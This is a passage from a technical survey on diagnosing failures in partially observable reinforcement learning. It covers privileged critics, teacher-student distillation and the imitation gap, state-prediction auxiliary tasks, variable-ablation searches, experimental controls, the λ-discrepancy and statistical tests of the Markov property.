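| GSM8K | 80.38 | 86.85 | 83.76 | 83.53 |

At λ = 0, the privileged critic raised the AIME score by almost 18 points. Part of that gain came from λ = 0 being a poor setting for the ordinary critic, which did better at λ = 0.99. With each critic at its better setting, the gain is 12 points. The count of 1,024 responses excludes the other attempts that the privileged critic read.

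As in Gözel's problem, the critic's quality mattered most when the algorithm relied on it after one step. Manvi and colleagues say there was no consistent gain at λ = 0.99 because this setting mostly uses the final reward. This explanation is doubtful for long responses, because a reward 1,000 tokens away has a weight of only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The setting also spreads the credit for each change in estimated value over the hundred or so tokens before it, which may have blurred what the better critic had learned.

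More privileged information is not always better. Manvi and colleagues also gave a critic the response it was judging and that response's reward. This critic reached zero training error by copying the reward, and its estimates did not correlate with those of their main critic. Subtracting such an estimate from the reward leaves zero at every token, so the policy would learn nothing. To avoid biasing the updates, the extra information should not depend on the token the policy is about to choose. A reference answer or an independent attempt meets this condition, but the rest of the same response does not.

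### When the critic improves and the policy doesn't

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, gave a reference answer only to the critic and found mixed results. With about 40,300 mathematics problems, training was faster and the AIME 2025 score was higher. With only 1,460 problems, the training reward also rose faster, but the AIME score peaked earlier and then declined, a sign of overfitting that the training reward alone would not have revealed.

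Qi and colleagues also trained a model on open-ended questions, with another model grading its responses against a written rubric. Giving the critic the rubric improved its predictions but not the policy's reward. They suggest that the task may have been too simple for the extra input to matter.

Some of the improvements needed no privileged information. The ordinary critic could predict values outside the range of possible rewards, and restricting it to that range made training more stable. A gain from a privileged critic may therefore point to a fault in the ordinary critic that the experimenter can fix directly.

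If the policy doesn't improve, the experimenter should check whether the critic's predictions did. If they didn't, the critic may have failed to use its extra input, and the run provides little evidence about the original agent. If they did, poor value estimates were probably not the main obstacle, but the policy may still have trouble learning. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) proves that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, the basic form of asymmetric actor-critic can need an amount of experience that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the task, even when the critic receives both the history and the state. The learning rule could therefore still be the cause of the failure when a run with a privileged critic fails.

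## Using the state as a teacher or as a prediction target

Training can also use the state without giving it to the agent's policy or critic. A teacher can learn the task from the full state while a student learns to copy the teacher from ordinary observations, or the agent can learn to predict the state from its own history as an extra task. As with a privileged critic, the deployed agent receives only ordinary observations, so a better result shows that those observations allowed a better policy than the original training found.

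### A teacher that never has to look

Teacher-student training, also known as expert distillation, usually has four steps:

1. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the teacher on the full state.
2. The teacher or the student acts in the simulator, which records the state and the observation at every step.
3. The teacher gives the action it would take in each recorded state.
4. The student learns to choose the same action from its observation or history.

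In behavior cloning, only the teacher acts in step 2. In DAgger, a common alternative, the student acts, and the teacher labels the situations the student reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.

A successful teacher, like any successful full-state agent, shows that the reward and the algorithm can work when nothing is hidden. A low student score is harder to interpret, because the student may lack information or the teacher's actions may be the wrong ones to copy.

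In the tiger problem, the teacher opens the safe door at once and earns 10. The student can't tell the episodes apart on the first step. The teacher opens the left door in half of them and the right door in the other half, so the student learns to open a door at random and earns −45 on average. The teacher never listens, so the student can't learn to listen by copying it. DAgger doesn't help, because even if the student listened, the teacher's label would still be to open a door.

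Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, prove that this is general. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the copying student ends up with the policy

π_student(a | h) = Σₛ b(s) π_teacher(a | s)

A student that imitates a teacher with access to the state, but can't observe the full state itself, averages the teacher's actions over the states it might be in. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) attributes the resulting problem, which it calls the imitation gap, to this "policy averaging".

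If the teacher is optimal, the terms of the gap identity give

teacher's return − student's return = information gap + policy-class gap + student's learning gap

The imitation gap is the part of the student's learning gap that more data can't remove. In the four small tasks below, the best return possible from the history is known, so the imitation gap can be separated from the information gap.

| Task | Teacher | Best policy from the history | Copying student | Information gap | Imitation gap |
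|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger problem | 10 | 5.16 | −45 | 4.84 | 50.16 |
| Two doors, no listening | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Frozen Lake | 10.66 | 4 | −26.6 | 6.66 | 30.6 |
| Tiger Door | 6 | 2 | −54 | 4 | 56 |

Frozen Lake and Tiger Door are grid tasks from Warrington and colleagues. The reward is -2 for each move, 20 for reaching the goal and -100 for hitting a hazard. In Frozen Lake, the hazard is a patch of weak ice that the student can't see. The teacher always crosses the lake and avoids the patch, so the student crosses too, although its safe choice is to walk around the lake.

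In Tiger Door, a short detour to a button reveals the hazard. The teacher doesn't need the button, so the student copying it also skips the detour and goes straight to one of the two possible goal locations. The scores fit a route of seven moves with a penalty of 2 per move. A correct guess earns 20 − 14 = 6 and a wrong one −100 − 14 = −114, which average −54. The detour adds two moves and guarantees a return of 2. Missing information therefore explains only 4 of the 60 points between the teacher's 6 and the student's −54, and the rest comes from copying the wrong behavior. An experimenter who saw only those two scores might overestimate how much the student needs to see the hazard.

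The task with two doors and no listening comes from *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025). The left door gives a reward of 2 when it is correct, and the right door gives 1. A student that copies the teacher chooses at random and averages 0.75, while always choosing left would average 1. An imitation gap can therefore arise even when no action would reveal more information. The teacher's labels show which door is correct in each episode, but not that the left door gives the larger reward.

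### When copying works

Copying is safe if the student can reproduce the teacher's actions exactly, a condition that Warrington and colleagues call identifiability. The student can do this without knowing the state, as long as the teacher acts the same way in all the states that the student confuses. In Whitehead and Ballard's row of seven positions, two positions look alike, but moving right is correct in both. A student that copies the teacher would learn the best policy, even though one-step Q-learning fails with the same observations.

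In the combination lock, the teacher enters the same correct sequence in every episode, so a student that tracks the step number can copy it without seeing the state. Giving the policy the state raises performance in both the lock and the tiger problem, so this test doesn't distinguish them. A student that copies the teacher succeeds only in the lock, which shows that the lock's original observations were sufficient.

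Before training a student, the experimenter can check whether the teacher's action changes with the hidden state while the student's input stays the same. *PriPG-RL* (Amiri, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) defines the set of observations where this happens for a robot guided by a planner. No policy that uses only the current observation can copy the planner on those observations. For a student with memory, the experimenter would compare histories instead of single observations.

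*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, by Yang Cai and colleagues, shows that distillation is guaranteed to work efficiently when the agent's history always determines the current state. The ordinary T-maze meets this condition, but the tiger problem and the T-maze with its sign behind the starting position do not.

Their method keeps the teacher's policy and adds a decoder that infers the current state from the previous state, the last action and the new observation. The simulator supplies the true states, so training the decoder amounts to filling in a table. In the T-maze, the decoder would learn that the goal's side doesn't change while the agent moves along the corridor. The deployed agent decodes the state at every step and takes the teacher's action for it. If the decoder makes a mistake in at most a fraction ε of episodes, and each of the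 H steps gives a reward of at most 1, the agent's average return is at most Hε below the teacher's.

The number of training episodes this takes grows only polynomially with the number of states, actions, observations and steps. Without access to the state, it can grow exponentially with the number of steps the agent has to look back.

When the condition doesn't hold, copying can fail even in a task with one step, two states, two observations and two actions. Let c measure how clearly the observations distinguish the states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Cai and colleagues construct tasks in which the copying student's loss is arbitrarily close to (1 − c)/4 of the maximum reward, no matter how much data it has. At c = 0.2, this limit is a fifth of the maximum reward.

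They also compared four methods on eight sets of small random problems that met the condition. Distillation had the highest average reward in all eight, but some of its leads were tiny, such as 6.54 against 6.51.

The same paper contains the proof, mentioned earlier, that basic asymmetric actor-critic can need more than a polynomial amount of experience. In each round, this method collects a batch of episodes and does computation roughly proportional to the batch's size. For the tasks in the proof, finding a near-optimal policy takes more than polynomial computation under standard assumptions, so the method must also collect more than a polynomial number of episodes. Cai and colleagues' version does more computation per round. It updates the policy for every possible short history, including those it hasn't visited, and averages the critic's estimates over a learned belief. It therefore needs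 only a polynomial number of episodes, but still more than polynomial computation.

The proof covers tasks whose observations are informative but need not determine the state. Distillation has no guarantee on those tasks either, so the proof doesn't show that distilling a teacher is better than using a privileged critic.

### Changing the teacher

Warrington and colleagues propose to close the imitation gap by changing the teacher. Their method, A2D, trains teacher and student together by repeating three steps:

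1. Collect episodes, at first with a mixture of the two policies and later with the student alone.
2. Adjust the teacher by reinforcement learning so that the student's return rises.
3. Train the student to copy the adjusted teacher.

In Tiger Door, a student that imitates a teacher walking straight to the goal hits the hazard half the time. The adjustment therefore moves the teacher toward the button, even though the teacher doesn't need it. On both grids, A2D reached the best return possible without the state, in about as many steps as ordinary reinforcement learning needed with the full state. Agents that learned directly from images didn't find a good policy within the same budget, with or without a privileged critic.

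Warrington and colleagues also tested A2D in a driving simulator. In half of the episodes, a child runs into the road from behind a parked truck. The teacher's input includes whether the child is there, and the teacher slows down only if so. The truck blocks the student's camera view, so a student that copies this teacher approaches too fast and brakes too late. The A2D student learned more slowly than the student that copied the original teacher, but it avoided the collisions.

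*Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) points out that A2D needs a teacher that it can modify and train from scratch alongside the student, which rules out a human or a fixed planner. The adjusted teacher also starts to behave as if it couldn't see the state, so its score no longer shows what the full state allows. The experimenter should therefore record the original teacher's score first. If the student then improves when only the teacher changes, at least part of the earlier shortfall came from the teacher it was copying.

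### Copying or learning from reward

It is also useful to compare the copying student with an agent that learns from reward using the same observations and network. If the student scores higher, the reward-trained agent has a learning gap. If the student scores lower, missing information can't explain all of the student's shortfall. In Pinto and colleagues' robot tasks, students trained with DAgger learned much faster at first but leveled off below agents trained with a state critic, even though the policies in both groups received images.

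In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) investigated when each approach works better. They trained a simulated two-legged walker, dog and humanoid to move, using the last three camera frames as input. DAgger gave the best results on all three and learned faster than direct reinforcement learning. Behavior cloning did about as well as DAgger on the walker but worse on the two harder bodies.

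They then added random noise to every motor command for the humanoid and the dog. As the noise increased, direct reinforcement learning's lead over DAgger generally grew. Giving the agents more past frames sometimes helped direct reinforcement learning but didn't help DAgger.

To explain this, Song and colleagues analyze a model in which each observation identifies the state with probability 1 − δ and may otherwise mislead. If the state changes predictably, the student can use earlier observations to correct a misleading one, and it soon becomes nearly certain of the state. An ideal copy of the teacher then loses an amount proportional to δ, regardless of the episode's length.

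If the state changes at random, earlier observations help much less, and the student can make a new error at every step. In the worst case, the gap between the student's behavior and the teacher's grows in proportion to the number of steps, no matter how many past observations the student receives. With δ = 0.01, the student would misread the state about once in 100 steps. An agent that learns from reward faces the same uncertainty, but it can learn to choose actions that are good on average across the states it might be in.

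In a task with a noise level of 0.2, some teachers trained with more noise produced better students than the teacher trained at 0.2 did, by a large margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. According to Song and colleagues, extra noise makes the teacher act more alike in similar states, so confusing those states harms the student's performance less. The benefit disappeared when the task had no noise. Changing only the teacher can therefore raise a student's score, even if the student's observations, reward and learning rule stay the same.

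Song and colleagues didn't study tasks where the agent must seek out information, so DAgger's success on these bodies doesn't show that it would work on problems like the tiger problem.

### Learning to search from a teacher that doesn't

In some tasks, a privileged teacher can teach a student to search. Suppose a prize stays behind the same one of three doors for several attempts, and the teacher always goes to the correct door. A student that copies the teacher and ignores past attempts picks a door at random each time and needs three attempts on average to find the prize.

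In *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026) let the student make its own attempts, then train it to copy the teacher's next attempt, with the student's earlier attempts as part of its input. If the student tried door A and found nothing, the teacher tries B or C. The student learns to try a new door after each failure and needs only two attempts on average.

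DAgger also uses situations that the student has reached, but it labels one step at a time, so the student can head for B on one step and for C on the next. Poddar and colleagues' method, ASTEROID, uses the teacher's whole attempt as the target, which teaches the student to stick with one guess until it has tested it. In their experiments, DAgger did worse than behavior cloning, whereas it did better with walking bodies, where the images nearly determined the state.

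The method depends on the teacher's actions revealing information when they fail, as trying a door does. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that the student can't reduce its uncertainty if the information comes only from actions the teacher doesn't take. The student therefore wouldn't learn to listen for the tiger or to press the button in Tiger Door.

In one task, a robot arm must find a peg on a table and insert it into a hole using only a wrist camera. A teacher given the full state succeeded about 90% of the time and the ASTEROID student about 78%, while students that copied the teacher directly largely failed. Since 78% was possible with the wrist camera, missing information can explain at most about 12 percentage points of the gap between the teacher and the direct copiers. The rest must come from how those students used their history or from what they copied.

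Poddar and colleagues also had a real robot arm pick up a cube with its cameras off, using only the positions of its joints and gripper. They report a 40% improvement over behavior cloning, based on ten trials.

ASTEROID was also compared with rapid motor adaptation, an older method developed for legged robots. In that method, the student learns to predict the teacher's privileged input from its own history, and the unchanged teacher acts on the prediction. This student never learned to search. When its prediction was uncertain, the teacher received inputs unlike any it had trained on. In the tiger problem, such an input might be a tiger position halfway between the two doors.

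### Predicting the state during training

The designer can also train the agent to predict the state as an extra task and discard the predictions after training. Unlike a separate state-prediction probe, this task changes what the agent's memory stores. If the policy improves, the history contained enough information for the better policy, but ordinary training had failed to learn a representation that extracted and kept it.

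A correct prediction can still be uncertain. In the tiger problem, after a single sound from the left, the correct prediction is an 85% chance that the tiger is on the left. A network that outputs 85% has learned everything the history contains about the tiger's location, and its remaining errors come from missing information.

The Informed Dreamer, from 2024, applies this idea to Dreamer, the model-learning agent from the sliding puzzles, which trains its policy on sequences its model generates. Dreamer's recurrent network learns to predict the next reward and observation. The Informed Dreamer's network predicts the privileged information instead of the observation, along with the reward, and after training the agent needs only ordinary observations. Both agents have a prediction task, so if the Informed Dreamer does better, simply having such a task can't explain the difference.

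*Reinformed Dreamer* (Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in this design. At each step, an encoder turns the new observation into a short code, and a decoder has to reconstruct the privileged information from the code and the agent's memory. But the code can't contain anything that the observation and memory lack. If the agent could be at either end of a corridor, the decoder's best guess is the average of the two positions, which is the middle of the corridor.

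In mathematical terms, the quantity that training maximizes is

log-probability of the correct prediction − D

where D measures how far the codes computed from observations are from those that would best explain the privileged information and the reward. When the privileged information goes beyond the observation, D generally can't fall to zero. Lambrechts and colleagues therefore argue that the Informed Dreamer doesn't benefit from the additional state information. They suggest that its advantage may instead come from no longer having to predict irrelevant details of the observations. In that case, an improvement over Dreamer would not show that the agent had become better at inferring the state.

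Their revised agent, the Reinformed Dreamer, has a second encoder that receives the privileged information during training. Training pulls the model's forecast of the next code toward this encoder's output, and pulls the ordinary encoder's output toward the forecast. After training, the agent uses the ordinary encoder and drops the second one.

They tested it on three groups of tasks, with one million training steps and five seeds each:

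| Tasks | Ordinary observation | Privileged information |
|---|---|---|
| Varying Mountain Hike | Noisy altitude | Exact position and orientation |
| POPGym | Partial view of a game or control task | Full state |
| Velocity Control | Velocities of the joints | Positions of the joints |

The Reinformed Dreamer matched or beat both earlier versions in all but four environments, and took about 20% longer to train. Another agent, Scaffolder, learns one world model from privileged information and another from ordinary observations, and took roughly 80% to 120% longer to train than Dreamer. The Reinformed Dreamer matched or beat Scaffolder in every environment except two Mountain Hike and two Velocity Control tasks.

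If the extra task doesn't improve the policy, the experimenter should check how accurate the predictions are on new episodes. Accurate predictions suggest that the representation was not the main obstacle. Inaccurate predictions, like a failed probe, don't show whether the history lacks the information. Predicting every detail of the state may also leave the network too little capacity for the few details that matter. Predicting only the suspected variable, such as the sign in the T-maze, avoids this.

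A prediction task also doesn't reward the agent for seeking information. In the T-maze whose sign stands behind the starting position, an agent that never turns around can do no better than predict 50–50. The extra training can improve its memory only once it starts visiting the sign.

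## Finding the input at fault and ruling out other causes

If giving the agent the full state improves its performance, the experimenter still has to find out which part of the state helped. A simulator's state may contain hundreds of variables, while the deployed agent may have room for only one more sensor. The improvement may also come from something other than the added information, such as easier exploration or a larger network.

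### Adding and removing variables

The experimenter can add privileged variables to the original observation one at a time, or remove variables from the full state one at a time. The two searches can lead to opposite conclusions.

Suppose the state contains two hidden bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for correctly guessing whether they match. Knowing only one bit doesn't help, because the other is equally likely to match it or not. In a second task, the agent has to guess a single hidden bit, which the simulator stores in two variables. The table shows the best average reward in each task.

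| Variables the agent receives | Do the two bits match? | One bit, stored twice |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the matching task, adding one variable at a time misses both bits, while removing one at a time finds both. In the other task, adding one at a time finds both copies, but removing either makes no difference because the agent still has the other. Both searches are therefore worth running.

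Both can miss larger combinations, and testing every subset of 20 variables would take more than a million runs. A faster method starts with the full state and removes the variables in turn, restoring each only if performance falls. This takes 20 runs, not counting repeats with different seeds, and ends with a set in which every variable is needed. It works in both tasks above, although in the second the order of removal determines which copy is kept. The method assumes that an extra input never harms training, which was false for the count of inspected points in the spacecraft task.

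When the state has hundreds of variables, the experimenter can first remove whole groups, such as all velocities, and then split any group whose removal lowers performance. If only one of 64 variables matters, repeated halving finds it in six rounds. The rest of the state should stay in the input during these runs, because two variables may help only when the agent sees both. If the experimenter added one half of the state at a time to the original observation, and those two variables fell in different halves, neither half would help.

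### A search over a robot's sensors

Kim and Ha (2020), in *Observation Space Matters*, automated this kind of search for four simulated control tasks: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a running cheetah and a double pendulum on a cart. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Train an agent on basic sensor readings, such as joint angles and the body's orientation.
2. Add a randomly chosen group of related inputs and train a new agent, for 200,000 steps in most tasks.
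3. Keep the group if the score improves.
4. After each accepted group, test the inputs separately and delete any that seem unnecessary.

Kim and Ha call the last step a Dropout-Permutation test. It trains an additional policy while randomly dropping a fraction of the inputs, so that the policy doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. It then replaces one input at a time with random values from that input's usual range and measures

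relative change = (score with the input randomized − original score) / original score

A large fall means the policy was using the input, and a rise suggests that the input was doing harm.

To check the test, Kim and Ha gave the hopper its horizontal position, which slows learning. The results depended on how many inputs they dropped during training:

| Inputs dropped in training | Original score | Score with horizontal position randomized | Change |
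|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 688 | 1,010 | +47% |
| 10% | 1,051 | 1,451 | +38% |
| 5% | 1,138 | 1,316 | +16% |
| 1% | 2,685 | 983 | −63% |

A policy that has come to depend on an input will fail when that input's values are scrambled, even if a policy trained without the input would have done better. This is why the harmful input looks essential at 1%. Scrambling the inputs of a trained policy measures how much it relies on them, so the experimenter has to retrain without an input to learn whether it is useful.

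The search added the body's linear velocity in nine of ten runs for the hopper, all ten for the walker and seven for the cheetah. It added foot-contact signals in no runs for the hopper, three for the walker and two for the cheetah, although engineers often consider contact important for legged robots. The inputs it found matched or beat both the basic sensors and the benchmark's standard inputs, except on the cheetah, where a smaller set worked better.

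The search keeps a group only if it helps immediately, so it would reject both bits of the matching task if they were in different groups. Kim and Ha note that learning speed depends on combinations of inputs.

### Testing a signal before and after training

The experimenter can also search over the critic's input without changing the policy's observations. The result from *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* mentioned earlier allows this because it covers any state-dependent signal.

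One experiment used a pole-balancing task in which the policy receives the cart's position and the pole's angle but no velocities. Over 20 runs, the average final score was 0.06 with no extra input to the critic, 0.17 with the cart's velocity, 0.58 with the pole's angular velocity and 0.57 with the full state. Giving the critic the angular velocity alone therefore produced the whole recovery. Because the policy never received the angular velocity, the recovery came from closing a learning gap.

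In Concentration, a game of finding matching cards, giving the agent the full state raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.42, but no part of the state that the researchers tried raised it above 0.26. This may be another case in which the variables help only in combination. The evidence is weak, because the spread of the full-state scores was almost as large as their average.

Training an agent for every candidate signal is expensive, so the paper proposes two tests that don't require it. The first can run before training, on episodes from a random policy. Let G be the return from the current step onward. Models predict G and the signal i from the history and the action, leaving the residuals

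e_G = G − E[G | h, a]

e_i = i − E[i | h, a]

If the residuals are related, the signal contains information about the return that the history lacks. To judge whether the relation could be chance, the test shuffles the return residuals between episodes B times and computes

p = (1 + number of shuffles with at least the observed dependence) / (B + 1)

The second test trains one critic with the signal and one without, and compares their errors over an episode of T steps:

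L = (1/T) Σₜ [(Q(hₜ, aₜ) − Gₜ)² − (Q(hₜ, iₜ, aₜ) − Gₜ)²]

A positive average L means that the signal improved the critic's predictions.

The researchers tried both tests on a small artificial task whose state has five features. The agent observes features 1 and 2, but the reward depends almost entirely on features 4 and 5. The last column shows the area under the return curve, in thousands, as a measure of learning. All figures are averages over ten runs.

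| Features added to the critic | p before training | Prediction gain L | p after training | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.170 | 0.007 | 0.397 | 108 |
| 4 | 0.119 | 0.035 | 0.043 | 108 |
| 5 | 0.191 | 0.018 | 0.232 | 110 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.035 | 0.064 | 0.003 | 123 |
| 3, 4 and 5 (full state) | 0.038 | 0.056 | 0.072 | 119 |

The ordinary critic scored 106. Features 4 and 5 together stood out in both tests and also improved learning the most. Feature 4 alone improved the critic's predictions but hardly helped the policy. The learning scores had standard deviations of 16 to 20, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

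The first test can also miss a variable that the agent badly needs. Suppose a T-maze has no sign, and a random policy turns up or down with equal probability. The return is high when the turn matches the goal's side. Because the test pools all actions, the opposite patterns for upward and downward turns cancel, and it finds no relation between the goal's side and the return. Running the test separately for each action would reveal the relation. The paper acknowledges that unrelated residuals don't prove a signal irrelevant, but its artificial task was unlikely to expose this case because the reward depends only on the state's features.

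### Leaked answers and easier exploration

Sometimes the responsible variable is one that no sensor could supply. A maze simulator may store the next move on the shortest path, and a card game may store the order of the deck. A policy that receives the next card can predict it perfectly, but this doesn't show whether its view of the table was adequate. The experimenter should therefore remove stored answers and future random outcomes from the privileged input before running the test.

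An input can also help by making the reward easier to find. Suppose a maze has a goal that is always in the same corner, and reaching it gives the only reward, 1. Episodes start in random cells, and the agent observes its exact position, which is the full state because the goal never moves. The agent still fails from most cells, because random movement rarely reaches the goal unless it starts nearby.

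Now the experimenter adds an arrow that points along the shortest path to the goal. The agent soon learns to follow the arrow in episodes that start near the goal, and the same rule works everywhere else. Performance recovers, even though the agent could have computed the arrow's direction from its position. To check whether exploration was the problem, the experimenter can keep the original observation and start episodes beside the goal, then gradually move the starting point farther away. If the agent learns the whole maze this way, the original observation was sufficient.

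*Go-Explore* (2019) shows how large an effect exploration can have. This method for hard Atari games keeps an archive of situations it has reached. It restores the simulator to one of them, takes random actions from there and adds any new situations to the archive. A network then learns to play from the best action sequences, starting near the end of each sequence and working backward.

The archive needs a rule for deciding which situations count as the same. One version compares shrunken screen images, and another uses knowledge of the game, such as the character's room and coordinates. In both versions, the network that finally plays the game receives only the screen. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) reported higher scores for a later version of the method.

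| Game | Year | Without game knowledge | With game knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2019 | 43,763 | 666,474 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2020 | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |
| Pitfall | 2019 | No reward found | 59,494 |
| Pitfall | 2020 | 6,954 | 102,571 |

In the 2019 experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, knowledge of the room and coordinates raised the score about fifteenfold, even though the policy was not given this information. An experimenter who gave the same variables directly to a policy and saw a similar rise might wrongly conclude that the screen lacked essential information.

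Pitfall is less clear, because some of its places look almost identical but require different actions. Shrinking the images merges such places in the archive, and the room number separates them. The 2019 network also failed to learn from the longest action sequences, possibly because it couldn't tell similar places apart. The game may therefore have both an exploration problem and an observation problem.

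Ecoffet and colleagues also compared exploration methods while keeping the knowledge fixed. A simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf, with no reward for partial progress. Go-Explore reliably found ways to do this. A second algorithm, which rewarded the robot for reaching unfamiliar situations, used the same description of those situations but never found the reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used.

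### Controls for the extra input

A new input also changes the size of the network and the course of training. The random code that helped a robot in a maze, for instance, only repeated the position it already knew. Each of the following controls excludes a different explanation:

| Control | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Train with privileged values from other episodes | A benefit from the input's size, range or typical pattern over time |
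| Train with the same number of random inputs | A benefit from extra weights or added noise |
| Use the same network and layer widths | A benefit from a better or larger network |
| Tune both agents equally | Settings that happen to suit only one input |
| Run enough seeds | Chance differences between runs |
| Write down predictions first | An explanation chosen to fit the result |

For the first control, the experimenter records privileged values in some episodes and feeds them to the agent in others, in their original order. The values look realistic but no longer describe the agent's situation. If they help as much as the true values, the improvement did not come from information about the current episode.

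This control fails for variables that take the same values in every episode. A step counter from another episode still shows the correct time, so shuffling episodes leaves its information intact. The experimenter has to shuffle the time steps of such variables as well. Values from another episode can also mislead the agent, for example by indicating that it is inside a wall. The experimenter should therefore compare the control run with the original agent as well as with the fully informed one.

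Random inputs are a simpler way to check the effect of network size. Adding 100 inputs to a layer of 256 units adds 25,600 weights, and random inputs add the same number without giving the agent any information. Kim and Ha found that adding random numbers had no noticeable effect on the hopper task, so extra inputs alone probably don't explain their results there. The network type should also stay the same, because changing it often had a larger effect than removing information in Tao and colleagues' masked-control tasks.

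The number of seeds can change the apparent direction of an effect. In one memory task from *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, the agent has to keep naming the suit of the first card it was shown. Giving that card to the critic lowered the average score from 0.83 to 0.35, although one would expect it to help. With 20 seeds per condition, the difference is about twice its standard error. With five, the two would have been about equal, and the experimenter could easily have seen the score rise instead.

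Testing many variables makes a false positive more likely. If none of 20 variables has any effect and the experimenter runs an independent test of each at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive is 64%. The experimenter should therefore repeat the best-performing run with new seeds.

Predictions are most useful when they distinguish between the likely causes. In the maze with the arrow, an experimenter who suspects exploration would predict that the original agent will succeed if training starts it near the goal and gradually moves the starting point farther away, and that arrows from other episodes won't help. If the original agent still fails from distant cells, exploration was not the only problem.

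### Weaning the agent off the input

Another way to find out whether the original observations are sufficient is to let the agent use the privileged information during training and then take it away. An abrupt removal may break a policy that has come to rely on it. Kamienny, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2020), in *Privileged Information Dropout in Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by using the information only to control noise. During training, the network computes

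z = h(x) × noise

where x is the ordinary observation, h(x) is a set of features computed from it, and a second network uses the privileged information to set the amount of noise on each feature. Training favors more noise, so the second network has a reason to keep only the useful features clear. At test time the noise is zero, and the agent needs only x.

The test used a grid of three rooms in which the agent saw the 5 × 5 area around it. The agent received 10 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 per action. Across five seeds, the new method came closest to the performance of an agent that saw the whole grid. Only these two consistently succeeded from every starting position, and the others failed when they started in the room farthest from the goal.

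A control agent with the same kind of noise but no privileged information did no better than the ordinary agent, so the noise alone did not explain the result. A second control, whose noise followed a fixed schedule, did poorly, so the way the privileged information entered also mattered. The successful agent used only its ordinary view at test time, so that view was sufficient and the original failure lay in learning.

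The cause of that gap remains unclear. A linear probe decoded the agent's position from its memory with 88.8% accuracy, against 90.1% for the ordinary agent, so the method didn't make the position easier to decode. Kamienny and colleagues suggest studying whether the method improves exploration. If the agent had failed after being weaned off the privileged input, the result would have been ambiguous, because the observations might have been insufficient or the agent might still have depended on that input.

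### The λ-discrepancy

An experimenter without access to the simulator's state can compare the values that a critic learns at λ = 0, where it relies on its own estimate after one step, with those it learns at λ = 1 from complete returns. Allen and colleagues call the difference the λ-discrepancy:

Λ = √E[(Q₀(o, a) − Q₁(o, a))²]

Here Q₀ and Q₁ are the values that the two methods converge to for observation o and action a, and the average is over the observations and actions that occur under the policy.

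Take the T-maze without discounting, and a policy that walks to the junction and turns up with probability ⅔, whatever the sign showed. If the sign showed "up", the average return is

⅔ × 4 − ⅓ × 0.1 = 2.63

If the sign showed "down", the average is 1.27, so the λ = 1 estimates for the two signs are 2.63 and 1.27. The λ = 0 estimate is 1.95 for both signs because the next observation is the same corridor cell. The λ = 1 and λ = 0 estimates differ by 0.68 at the start and match everywhere else. With ten corridor cells, the start is one of 12 observations per episode, so Λ = 0.68/√12, or about 0.20. If the sign stays visible throughout, the estimates match everywhere and Λ is zero.

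Λ can be zero for several other reasons. If the policy tosses a fair coin at the junction, both signs have an average return of 1.95, and Λ is zero even though the agent has not retained information it needs. Allen and colleagues prove that if any policy without memory gives a nonzero Λ, almost all of them do, so a small random change to the policy will almost certainly make Λ nonzero.

In some tasks, Λ is zero for every policy without memory. Allen and colleagues' example, Parity Check, has the same structure as the two matching bits. The agent sees two colors in succession, then must go up if they belong to the same family and down otherwise. Every observation has an average return of zero, so both methods give zero. Adding even one bit of memory that behaves randomly usually breaks this symmetry and makes Λ nonzero.

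The check also can't detect a missing sensor if the history contains no information about what the sensor would measure. If the agent in the tiger problem has to open a door without listening, both methods correctly value either door at −45, and Λ is zero. An agent that knew where the tiger was would earn 10, so the full state can help even when Λ is zero.

A nonzero value doesn't prove that the agent is losing reward, either. In Whitehead and Ballard's row of seven positions, two positions look the same but have different values, so the methods give different results even under the best policy. Partly trained critics can also differ simply because their estimates are inaccurate.

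Allen and colleagues also used the measure in training, by having recurrent agents reduce the difference between two critics. In a large version of RockSample, ordinary agents learned to leave immediately for a reward of 10 and never improved. Agents trained with the extra objective did better with the same observations, so the ordinary agents' shortfall was partly a failure to learn.

### Testing whether the past helps predict the future

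Another approach tests whether the observations are Markov, and it needs neither the state nor a critic. If they are Markov, the current observation and action predict what happens next as well as the entire history does. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a score between 0 and 1 based on whether past observations improve predictions.

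Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, developed a formal statistical test. One model predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. A second predicts the previous observation and action from the same information. In simplified form, the test computes the average of

[f(next) − predicted f(next)] × [g(previous) − predicted g(previous)]

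for many randomly chosen wave-like functions f and g. If the observations are Markov, the errors are unrelated and the average is zero. It remains zero if one of the two models is inaccurate, as long as the other is correct. For a diagnosis of the agent's reward, the reward should be among the predicted quantities unless the observations and action already determine it.

The same test can be used to estimate how much history an agent needs. The experimenter combines the last two observations into one input, then the last three, and so on, until the test no longer finds a violation. Shi and colleagues applied this to hourly records from six people with type 1 diabetes. The p-values for one to four hours of history were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so at the 1% level testing stopped at four hours. The policy learned from four hours also had the highest estimated value, −52.57, compared with −90.82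 for one hour. Eight hours gave −54.85, so the evidence for exactly four hours is not strong.

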